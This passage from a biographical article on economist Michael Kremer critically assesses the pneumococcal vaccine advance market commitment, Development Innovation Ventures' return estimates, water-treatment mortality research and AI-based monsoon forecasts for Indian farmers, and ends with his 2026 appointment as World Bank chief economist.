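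| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using one of the vaccines. Coverage in the countries that Gavi supports reached 49 percent in 2019, just above the world average of 48 percent, according to Gavi. India, by far the most populous of these countries, lowered the figure by starting only in 2017, and then in only five states.

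The estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives comes from Kremer and colleagues, who had been on the expert group that helped design the contract. They called it the best estimate available but cited no source for it. It also includes lives saved by vaccines that children would have received without an AMC.

### Discovery, factories and price

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thought the contract had failed to meet several of its aims. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) pointed out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Other manufacturers had started work on their own vaccines before the AMC existed, so the promise of money could do little to speed up their research.

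MSF is largely right about discovery. The older vaccine covered the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines against the strains common in poor ones were already in late-stage trials by 2007. Kremer said on Conversations with Tyler that the pledge had "led to" three new vaccines, which gives it too much credit for at least the first two. Even the third, from the Serum Institute, had substantial direct funding in addition to the pledge.

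In his paper with Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, Kremer argues instead that when a vaccine is nearly ready, the main task is to get firms to build enough capacity, and that the hold-up problem applies to factories as much as to laboratories. To see whether the AMC had helped, the three compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have been immunized, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

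That comparison covers only two vaccines, which could have spread at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the contract. Kremer and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened without the AMC, but they still thought it worthwhile. The vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life gained, so even a small chance that the AMC sped up adoption would justify the donors' spending. Outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* suggested further checks on the robustness of the estimates.

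MSF reported that supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, delaying the vaccine in 23 countries and leaving an estimated 26 million children born without access to it. The firms had built capacity for the amounts in their contracts, which were based on forecasts that proved too low. Rotavirus vaccine had worse shortages, but the episode shows that the success of linking money to capacity depends on how accurate the forecast is.

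MSF also objected to Pfizer's and GSK's profits. The two firms received 82 percent of the fund, and the designers had set the $3.50 price without good information about the firms' costs. Kremer and colleagues replied that offering too little is a much worse mistake for a donor than paying too much. Overpaying wastes some money, but if the offer is too low, a firm may refuse it and children may go without the vaccine.

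They put numbers on this. Each dose saves about 0.063 years of healthy life. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 frees $1.50 to spend on other health programmes. If h is the amount of healthy life that a dollar buys in those programmes, the lower price is worth trying only if the chance of the firms refusing it is less than

1.50h / (0.063 − 3.55h)

where $3.55 is what donors would pay per dose at the lower price, once the bonus, delivery costs and the country's own contribution are counted. If a year of healthy life costs $1,638 elsewhere, which was average income per person in Gavi countries in 2009, the chance must be below 1.5 percent. At $500 it must be below 5.4 percent, and at $150 below 25 percent.

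So the argument for a generous price is strong if the money would otherwise have gone to something ordinary, and much weaker if donors could have paid for something nearly as good as the vaccine. It also doesn't establish how high the price needed to be. Kremer and colleagues conceded that at least one of the firms would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both continued to supply at lower prices and one probably had much higher costs than the other. Still, $3.50 was far below the $12 or more that lower-income countries in the Americas were paying outside the AMC.

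They criticized their own design on the same grounds. Countries paid 20 cents a dose, and a free vaccine might have persuaded India to join earlier. Full Indian participation would have increased the number of children immunized by about half. They calculated that dropping the charge for every country would have been worth it if doing so gave a 9 percent chance of full Indian participation.

No AMC for a vaccine still far from being developed has had a trial comparable to the pneumococcal one. In a later model, presented in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022), Kremer, Levin and Snyder found that the best contract differs markedly depending on how far the product's development has progressed. The pneumococcal results are therefore weak evidence about the contract Kremer and Glennerster first proposed, which was meant to bring a malaria vaccine into existence.

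### COVID-19 vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments needed firms to build vaccine factories on a much larger scale. In 2020 Kremer, Susan Athey, Snyder, Alex Tabarrok and other economists formed the Accelerating Health Technologies group to advise governments on buying vaccines. Under a standard advance market commitment (AMC), a firm earns money only on approved doses, so it will hesitate to build a large factory while its vaccine may still fail in trials. Waiting for trial results would delay production by months. The group instead advised governments to pay for factories directly, before the results were in, and to spread the money over many candidates. Governments would bear most of the risk of failure, while firms would keep some reward for speed.

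In *Science* in 2021, the group estimated that capacity to make 3 billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 a course. It estimated that capacity for another billion courses would complete widespread vaccination more than four months sooner and be worth $576 to $989 a course. Governments were paying $6 to $40 a course. The estimates depend on forecasts of the pandemic's economic damage, but even if they were ten times too high, the extra capacity would still have been a bargain at most of those prices.

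The United States did much of what the group recommended. Its Operation Warp Speed programme backed six main candidates and paid for production before trials had finished. Its first contract with Pfizer was closer to an AMC, with the government promising $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, treat the programme as a case of AMC-like methods. The economists' influence is hard to judge, since officials had many reasons of their own to hurry.

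Poorer countries depended on COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme that Gavi helped to run and which drew heavily on the pneumococcal AMC. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Rich countries had signed contracts earlier and bought much of the early output. More factories would have eased the shortage for everyone, which was the group's main argument for building them.

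### Organizations that grew from the research

By 2020 Kremer had helped found at least five nonprofits, beginning with WorldTeach. He told Conversations with Tyler that nobody finds it strange when computer scientists or biologists start firms. He said running experiments is good preparation for starting one, since both involve repeatedly testing and adapting something.

The Bureau for Research and Economic Analysis of Development (BREAD), which began in 2002, is a network of development economists that includes Kremer. It holds conferences and circulates new work. It runs no programmes of its own, so there is no trial of its effects.

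Deworm the World helps governments deworm children at school. Since 2013 it has belonged to Evidence Action, a nonprofit that runs research-backed programmes. Governments do most of the work, with teachers handing out the pills, while the charity helps with planning, training and monitoring. Kenya adopted mass deworming nationally after Kremer and others presented the early results, and he estimated in 2020 that India was reaching about 150 million people a year. Many children elsewhere still go untreated. Worms build up slowly and mostly affect the poor, so there is little public demand for treatment. Kremer also blamed the fact that school deworming falls between the health and education ministries and is a priority for neither.

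GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, listed Deworm the World among its top charities until August 2022, when it limited the list to charities whose effects it was highly confident in. Deworm the World did not qualify because the case for deworming rested mainly on the long-term income gains found in the Busia trial, and GiveWell thought the true effect might be large or close to nothing. It did not conclude that deworming was a poor use of money. The findings on the mortality of the pupils' children came out after that decision.

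Evidence Action's other early programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, places tanks of chlorine beside wells and springs in East Africa and Malawi. People collecting water turn a valve to release the right dose into their container. In Kenyan trials by Kremer and others, far more households treated their water when chlorine was free at the source than when they had to buy it in a shop. The evidence that cleaner water saves children's lives comes from other studies, which Kremer later combined in a meta-analysis.

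Precision Development, founded as Precision Agriculture for Development, sends farming advice to mobile phones. In one trial, text messages raised yields by 8 percent. When Kremer, Raissa Fabregas and Frank Schilbach pooled several trials of digital advice in 2019, the average gain was about 4 percent, which is probably a better guide to what an ordinary programme will achieve. A message costs so little that even 4 percent would be worth a lot, provided farmers pay attention to it, which they often do not. In *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (2023), Kremer gives the example of a telephone advice line that 3.1 million farmers had used, though many soon gave up. Researchers raised the share who reached any advice from 52 to 63 percent by testing different versions of the menus on randomly chosen callers.

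### Development Innovation Ventures

Kremer also helped to create Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund for other people's ideas. It opened in 2010 at USAID, the American aid agency, with Kremer as scientific director. Applicants could come from any country or field, and the size of a grant depended on the evidence for the idea. In its early years, DIV gave up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a rigorous test, and up to $15 million to expand an idea that had passed its test.

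Stickers in Kenyan minibuses show why the middle stage is useful. The stickers urged passengers to speak up when the driver was reckless. Researchers recruited 2,300 drivers and offered half of them small cash prizes for keeping the stickers in place. Insurance claims involving injury or death fell by 60 percent, according to the Center for Global Development. DIV then paid for a repeat with five times as many vehicles. Accidents fell by 25 percent, a smaller effect but still very good for the price of a sticker. The scheme spread to more than 40,000 minibuses.

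Kremer and three colleagues, Sasha Gallant, Olga Rostapshova and Milan Thomas, set out to measure the return on the first 41 innovations DIV funded, between 2010 and 2012. Most had no reliable figures for their benefits, so the economists valued only a few of the successes and compared those benefits with the cost of the whole portfolio. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that nine innovations had reached more than a million people, and five of those had good enough data. For each of the five, the economists multiplied the number of people reached by the net benefit per person, then credited DIV with a share equal to its share of the money spent on developing the idea.

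Cheap reading glasses were one of the five innovations. DIV had contributed $430,000, about 5 percent of the development money. A trial had found that glasses raised tea pickers' productivity by 22 percent, and the economists assumed half that gain. With 6.8 million pairs distributed, DIV's share of the benefit was $31.8 million. The stickers added $2.6 million, and digital attendance monitoring, water dispensers and software for community health workers accounted for the remaining $247 million or so. The benefits to 2019 totaled $281 million, while the whole portfolio cost $16 million including administration, hence the figure of $17 in benefits for every dollar spent. An earlier version of the calculation had given $5.

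The result rests on five of the 41 innovations, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from three. Duflo and Kremer (2023) compare this with venture capital, where a few very large successes pay for many failures. The return is still real, since the glasses and stickers alone covered the cost of the portfolio twice. But without the three biggest successes, the fund's results would have been far more ordinary, and there is no guarantee that the next 41 innovations will include any as successful.

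The economists present $17 as a lower bound because they counted no benefits from the other 36 innovations. It is a lower bound only if the five they did count depended on DIV's money. The method splits the credit among funders but, as Kremer noted, does not show what would have happened without DIV. Some of these innovations might have found another funder. Kremer also disclosed that he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations.

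Larger grants did not reliably reach more people. The 24 pilots cost $2.4 million and reached about 20 million people, and 18 tests cost $9.6 million and reached 77 million. The one large award, $7.4 million for water dispensers, reached 2.2 million. These figures do not measure how much each person benefited, and safe water, unlike an attendance monitor, can save a child's life. Innovations were more likely to spread if they already had supporting evidence, cost little per person or involved an academic researcher, though 41 cases are too few to establish why.

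Over 14 years, DIV made 327 investments in 53 countries and paid for more than 150 randomized trials, according to the Center for Global Development. France set up a similar fund in 2021. DIV closed in early 2025, when the Trump administration halted foreign aid and then dismantled USAID. Some of DIV's staff helped direct $110 million of private money to projects that had lost their American funding.

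In February 2026 Kremer, Gallant and Jeff Brown, a former managing director of DIV, relaunched DIV as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund. It had raised $48 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving and an anonymous donor, and $20 million of this went to earlier grantees. The fund hopes to give away $25 million a year, Fortune (2026) reported, a little more than half of DIV's old budget. But the remaining $28 million is to be spent over four years, according to DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026). That is $7 million a year, so most of the planned money has still to come. In May GiveWell added $5 million for work on water. Grants are smaller than before, with a maximum of $1.5 million for ideas that are ready to expand.

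The new DIV Fund advertises a return of $39 per dollar. Its website, *Testing bright ideas*, calls this an "updated estimate" and refers readers to an analysis of an earlier subset of the grants. Until the full calculation is public, $17 is the better figure, with the qualifications above.

When DIV was part of USAID, it sometimes persuaded other departments to pay for projects it had endorsed, although critics said it was too isolated in its early years to do this well. The DIV Fund has to persuade governments and large donors as an outside organization, and it hopes the World Bank, among others, will adopt its recommendations.

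## Chicago, AI-based forecasts and the World Bank, 2020 to 2026

Kremer left Harvard less than a year after the Nobel announcement. On 1 September 2020 he became a University Professor at the University of Chicago, a rank for eminent scholars from outside the university. He was the 23rd person to hold it, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Development economist appointed to Kenneth C. Griffin Department of Economics and Harris* (2020). His main post was in the economics department, and he had a secondary one at the Harris School.

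Chicago had offered to have Kremer found and direct a new research group, the Development Innovation Lab (DIL). He told Bikales and Chen of the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson* that this commitment was "a tremendous opportunity" to learn how to address global poverty. Harvard's economics chair, Jeremy Stein, called the departure an "enormous loss" in a message to colleagues. Harvard Magazine's *Michael Kremer Departs for the University of Chicago* described it as part of a pattern, as Chicago had already recruited the economists Katherine Baicker in 2017 and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2018. The pandemic had also strained Harvard's finances, making it harder to keep people.

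### The Development Innovation Lab

The lab formally launched in April 2022. It brings researchers together with governments, firms and nonprofits to find promising ideas, test and improve them, and expand the ones that work. Kremer had worked with a charity in Busia, but several of the lab's projects need a government partner because governments run the water systems and weather services that the projects try to improve.

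Its research on drinking water shows how this works. Economists had known for years that chlorine reduces diarrhoea, but no single trial had followed enough children to show whether it saves lives. Kremer and four colleagues therefore pooled existing trials. They found 53 randomized trials of water treatment in poorer countries and asked each research team how many children had died. In *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (2023), one of the five explained that only 15 teams could supply usable figures, covering about 25,000 children. Many of the other teams had not collected or kept records of deaths because they expected too few to analyse.

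Kremer, Luby and colleagues found in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality* that water treatment cut the odds of a child dying by about 30 percent in the pooled data, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 51 percent. If 50 children in 1,000 would otherwise die before the age of five, a 30 percent cut in the odds would save about 14 of them. After allowing for variation between trials, they put the expected reduction in a new study at 23 percent, which is the more useful number for a donor or government deciding whether to pay for a new programme.

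The missing trials are the main reason to doubt the pooled estimate, which is too high if trial researchers were more likely to keep records of deaths when treatment seemed to be saving lives. The reason most of them gave, that deaths were too rare to study, is fairly reassuring but does not rule this out. But earlier estimates had mostly inferred deaths from carers' reports of diarrhoea. In an outside assessment, *Evaluation of water treatment and child mortality*, Sharma, Waddington and Masset (2024) praised the pooled study for obtaining unpublished data and measuring deaths directly.

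*Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021), a separate study, shows why pooling was necessary. It found that four years of free chlorine in rural Kenya reduced deaths before age five by 63 percent, or 1.4 percentage points, which implies that about 2.2 percent of children in the comparison group died. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.3 to 2.5 points, so its upper end is higher than the comparison group's death rate. The study is good evidence that chlorine saves some lives, but it provides little information about how many.

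Kremer and colleagues estimated that water treatment costs $28 to $72 per year of healthy life gained, depending on whether people get chlorine from a dispenser, from a device in the water pipe or from a clinic. GiveWell drew on the research when it recommended $64.7 million of new spending on water treatment, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, which houses the lab. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Kremer, Luby and colleagues, 2023) discloses that GiveWell had also helped to fund the research, so its recommendation isn't entirely independent. The lab is now working with India's government on adding chlorine automatically to piped rural water.

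### AI-based monsoon forecasts

The lab's largest project by number of people reached concerns the weather. A farmer who plants at the first heavy rain may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, and one who waits too long loses part of the growing season. The monsoon reaches southern India first and moves north over several weeks, so farmers further north need to know when it will arrive.

Conventional forecasts come from programs that simulate the atmosphere on supercomputers, which many poorer countries cannot afford. An AI model is instead trained on a huge record of past weather, and can often match conventional forecasts with a fraction of the computing power. According to OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026), weather services can combine several such models for a more accurate forecast than any one model gives. They can also adjust a model to predict what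 a farmer wants to know, such as when there will be enough rain to plant.

India's meteorological agencies and agriculture ministry tested and combined the models, some of which were open-access, IANS reported in *India's progress in AI holds lessons for wider developing economies* (2026). The government sent the forecasts to farmers through text messages, voice messages and AI-based advice services. Kremer co-directs the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts initiative, which supported the work. The Development Innovation Lab says the government sent forecasts to 38 million farmers.

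In 2025 the monsoon reached Kerala and the rest of the south early, then stalled unexpectedly. Kremer said on a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* (2026), that the AI forecasts had predicted the delay and that farmers heard about it from no other source. According to Kremer, researchers then surveyed farmers in the areas where the rains came late and found that they had transplanted more of their rice as seedlings, instead of sowing it directly, and had used more hybrid seed.

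The result is encouraging, but one season cannot show how often the forecasts will be right. Kremer did not mention a comparison group on the panel, and some farmers may have changed their plans simply because they could see that the rain was late. The Tribune's *India on track to use AI for public good* reported a stronger claim from Kremer, that the warnings had increased farmers' incomes "manifold". It gave no figures, and a gain that large would need much stronger evidence than a survey about seeds and planting.

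The World Bank credits Kremer's work on digital farming and forecasts with informing government programmes that reached more than 50 million people in Africa and South Asia. That total covers farming advice as well as weather, so it should not be added to the 38 million. Both numbers count people the programmes reached, many of whom may have ignored the message or been unable to act on it.

Trials by other researchers come closer to measuring the benefit. The OpenAI Foundation cites three, by Burlig and colleagues, by Cole, Goldberg, Harigaya and Zhu, and by Rudder and Viviano. It calls them "promising evidence" that timely forecasts change what farmers plant and spend, and that these decisions can raise incomes and reduce losses. The trials are better evidence that forecasts can help than the Indian survey is, but they do not measure what the 38 million Indian farmers gained in 2025.

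Before that season, Kremer (2024) wrote in the International Monetary Fund's magazine that better monsoon forecasts could bring Indian farmers more than $3 billion over five years, perhaps 100 times what the forecasts would cost. Spread over 38 million farmers, that would be about $16 each per year. The implied cost is about $30 million, or less than a dollar per farmer over the five years. The forecasts could therefore be a very good use of money even if the true benefit were a tenth of the projection. But a farmer who trusts a wrong forecast can lose a crop, so any measure of the benefit has to include the years when the forecast fails.

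In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, announced $60 million for six organizations to extend this kind of forecasting. They include the University of Chicago and Precision Development, which Kremer co-founded. Researchers at Chicago and at the University of California, Berkeley will help national weather services adapt AI models to predict the start and end of the monsoon, rain at harvest time and extreme heat. Precision Development will turn the forecasts into practical advice, and Digital Green, another recipient, will add them to a farming app that more than 2.1 million people use. An international maize and wheat research centre will work on predicting outbreaks of wheat disease.

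The foundation hopes to reach 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa within three years, at an average cost of 60 cents each. The programme would pay for itself if farmers gained only slightly more than that on average. But this target, too, is for reach, and counting the messages sent will not measure farmers' gains.

### Kremer's views on AI

Kremer argues about AI, as he did about vaccines, that companies will develop whatever they can sell at a profit, which excludes some of the most valuable uses of AI in poor countries. A weather forecast is a non-rival idea, like the inventions in his 1993 population model, and farmers who pay for one can pass it on to neighbours who don't. A company that sold forecasts would therefore earn much less than they were worth. To show how large such gaps can be, Kremer wrote in his 2024 article that inventors had patented more than 5,000 innovations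 for controlling the European maize borer, an insect pest, but only five for a similar insect that mainly damages crops in sub-Saharan Africa.

Teaching software has a different problem, which is that the government is often the only likely buyer and can hold down the price, much as a vaccine buyer can. Kremer told the New Delhi panel that developers who must sell to a single buyer will probably not get rich, so too few enter the market. He wants governments, development banks and charities to pay for early development and testing through funds like Development Innovation Ventures, which would also give governments more products to choose from. When the moderator asked whether there was a risk that institutions like the World Bank would move too slowly on AI, he answered, "I think there certainly is."

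One of his examples is a driving test that uses HAMS, an AI system developed by Microsoft's research group in India to assess learner drivers. Fifty-six test centres had installed it. Kremer and his colleagues obtained passenger ratings from Ola, a ride-hailing company, and found that 20 to 30 percent fewer drivers were rated unsafe where HAMS was in use. The Tribune reported a similar figure as a fall in unsafe driving "across India", but Ola's ratings cover only its own drivers. Kremer also did not explain on the panel how the researchers had separated the effect of the test from other differences between places.

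He also likes software that adjusts lessons to what each pupil already knows, and told The Tribune that it had produced good results in Rajasthan and Andhra Pradesh. The Kenyan textbook trial had also provided evidence for matching lessons to pupils' levels.

Kremer thinks AI tools need testing beyond the model's performance. He told the panel that a buyer should first check the model's output, for example whether it handles the local language. The next step is a trial of whether the tool helps people who make a proper effort to use it, followed by a test of whether ordinary teachers or nurses use it at all. After that, the supplier should keep testing improvements. Governments could require this continued testing and publication of the results in their contracts.

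His main worry about AI is that public services will not adopt it, leaving poor people without tools that richer people can buy. He also fears contracts that tie a government to one supplier, and rules copied from countries with different problems. Iqbal Dhaliwal of the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab gave the panel an example of the first risk. In one Indian state, a machine-learning program raised the chance of correctly identifying a bogus firm in the tax system from 38 to 55 percent at very low cost. The government refused to expand it, and Dhaliwal attributed the refusal to officials losing their power to decide which firms to raid.

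The economist Ufuk Akcigit raised a more fundamental objection. Many poor countries had few growing firms before AI arrived, and the best predictor of a firm's size was often the size of the owner's family or the number of sons. Akcigit argued that AI will not change this unless governments also fix the conditions in which firms operate. Kremer's examples concern public services rather than private firms, so they do not really address this objection. They are still useful if Akcigit is right, because a farmer can benefit from a forecast even where businesses struggle to grow.

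In these articles, interviews and talks, Kremer did not discuss extinction risk from AI or the explosive growth that other writers have derived from his 1993 model.

### Chief economist of the World Bank

The World Bank lends to developing countries and advises their governments. Its previous chief economist, Indermit Gill, held the post from September 2022 until he retired in August 2026. Gill is known for the idea of the "middle-income trap", in which countries escape poverty but then stop catching up with rich ones, according to the World Bank's *Indermit Gill*. He also oversaw the data work for Business Ready, an assessment of business conditions in up to 180 countries. It replaced a ranking the Bank had abandoned after revelations of irregular data and favouritism towards China, according to The American Bazaar's *World Bank chief economist Indermit Gill to retire in August* (2026).

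Kremer is the first World Bank chief economist to have won a Nobel prize before taking the job. Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Romer won theirs after leaving it, as the Ghanaian Times' *World Bank names Nobel laureate as chief economist* (2026) noted. He leads the Bank's research, data and analysis as senior vice president for development economics. Federalna's Bosnian report *Nobelovac Michael Kremer novi glavni ekonomista Svjetske banke* (2026) adds that he represents the Bank internationally and is responsible for its major publications.

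In the Bank's announcement, Kremer listed the challenges as creating jobs on a large scale, attracting private capital and providing health care and education. He also saw "huge opportunities" in new technologies. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, emphasized jobs too, since more than 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the coming decade. Kremer takes over after aid fell by 23 percent in 2025, the sharpest drop on record.

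Before Kremer joined the World Bank, he and the economist Michael Clemens argued that its central role was to influence policy by spreading ideas that could bring lasting growth and reduce poverty, according to the Center for Global Development. They estimated that the Bank cost donors $11 billion to $14 billion a year, including the opportunity cost of the money. If they were right about its role, the quality of the research and advice that the chief economist oversees may matter as much as the size of the Bank's loans. In the early 2000s, Kremer also proposed a way to stop dictators from borrowing money, looting it and leaving later citizens with the debt.

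Kremer gave his first prominent speech in the job on 8 October 2026, a week after starting. He spoke about AI at the New Delhi launch of the *World Development Report 2026*, the Bank's main annual study. The Bank had published the report, which is about AI in developing countries, in August, when Gill was still chief economist. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes the report as the first comprehensive assessment of the subject, covering how firms and governments use AI, what holds them back and how to manage the risks.

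Kremer told the audience that expanding a successful AI project requires people and institutions as well as software. He cited the monsoon forecasts as a case where companies have little reason to invest but the benefit to society is high, and said that Ethiopia was now following India's lead. He had made largely the same argument in 2024, but he was now making it for an institution that can help governments pay for such systems.

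In its announcement, the Bank described Kremer as the current director of the Development Innovation Lab and did not say whether he would keep that post or his professorship.

Ogden found some irony in the appointment. A decade earlier, Kremer had belonged to an "upstart" group of economists and charities that challenged the World Bank's emphasis on the wider economy and promoted programmes they could test, such as deworming and bed nets. Now Kremer was becoming the Bank's chief economist, just as governments were returning to industrial and energy policy.

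Renewed interest in those larger questions has also revived criticism of the upstarts' methods. Moss, in *More evidence won’t save development*, argues, like Pritchett, that trials cannot explain how countries grow rich, since researchers cannot, for example, assign industrialization at random. Hanney, in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, argues similarly that studying AI's effects on whole economies calls for scenarios and large-scale models. Much of what Kremer now has to advise on is of this kind, though neither Moss nor Hanney was writing about his appointment.

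The limits of trials are clearest with jobs. A trial could test whether an AI tool makes a clerk faster, but it could not show how many clerks India will employ in ten years. Johannes Zutt of the World Bank told the New Delhi panel that AI could make people more effective in about 15 or 16 percent of South Asian jobs. He also expected losses in entry-level office work, and said that the Bank itself was advertising fewer junior professional jobs than a few years earlier. Kremer has worked on growth theory, and the Bank employs economists who study whole economies, but his best evidence on AI still comes from individual public services such as forecasts and driving tests.
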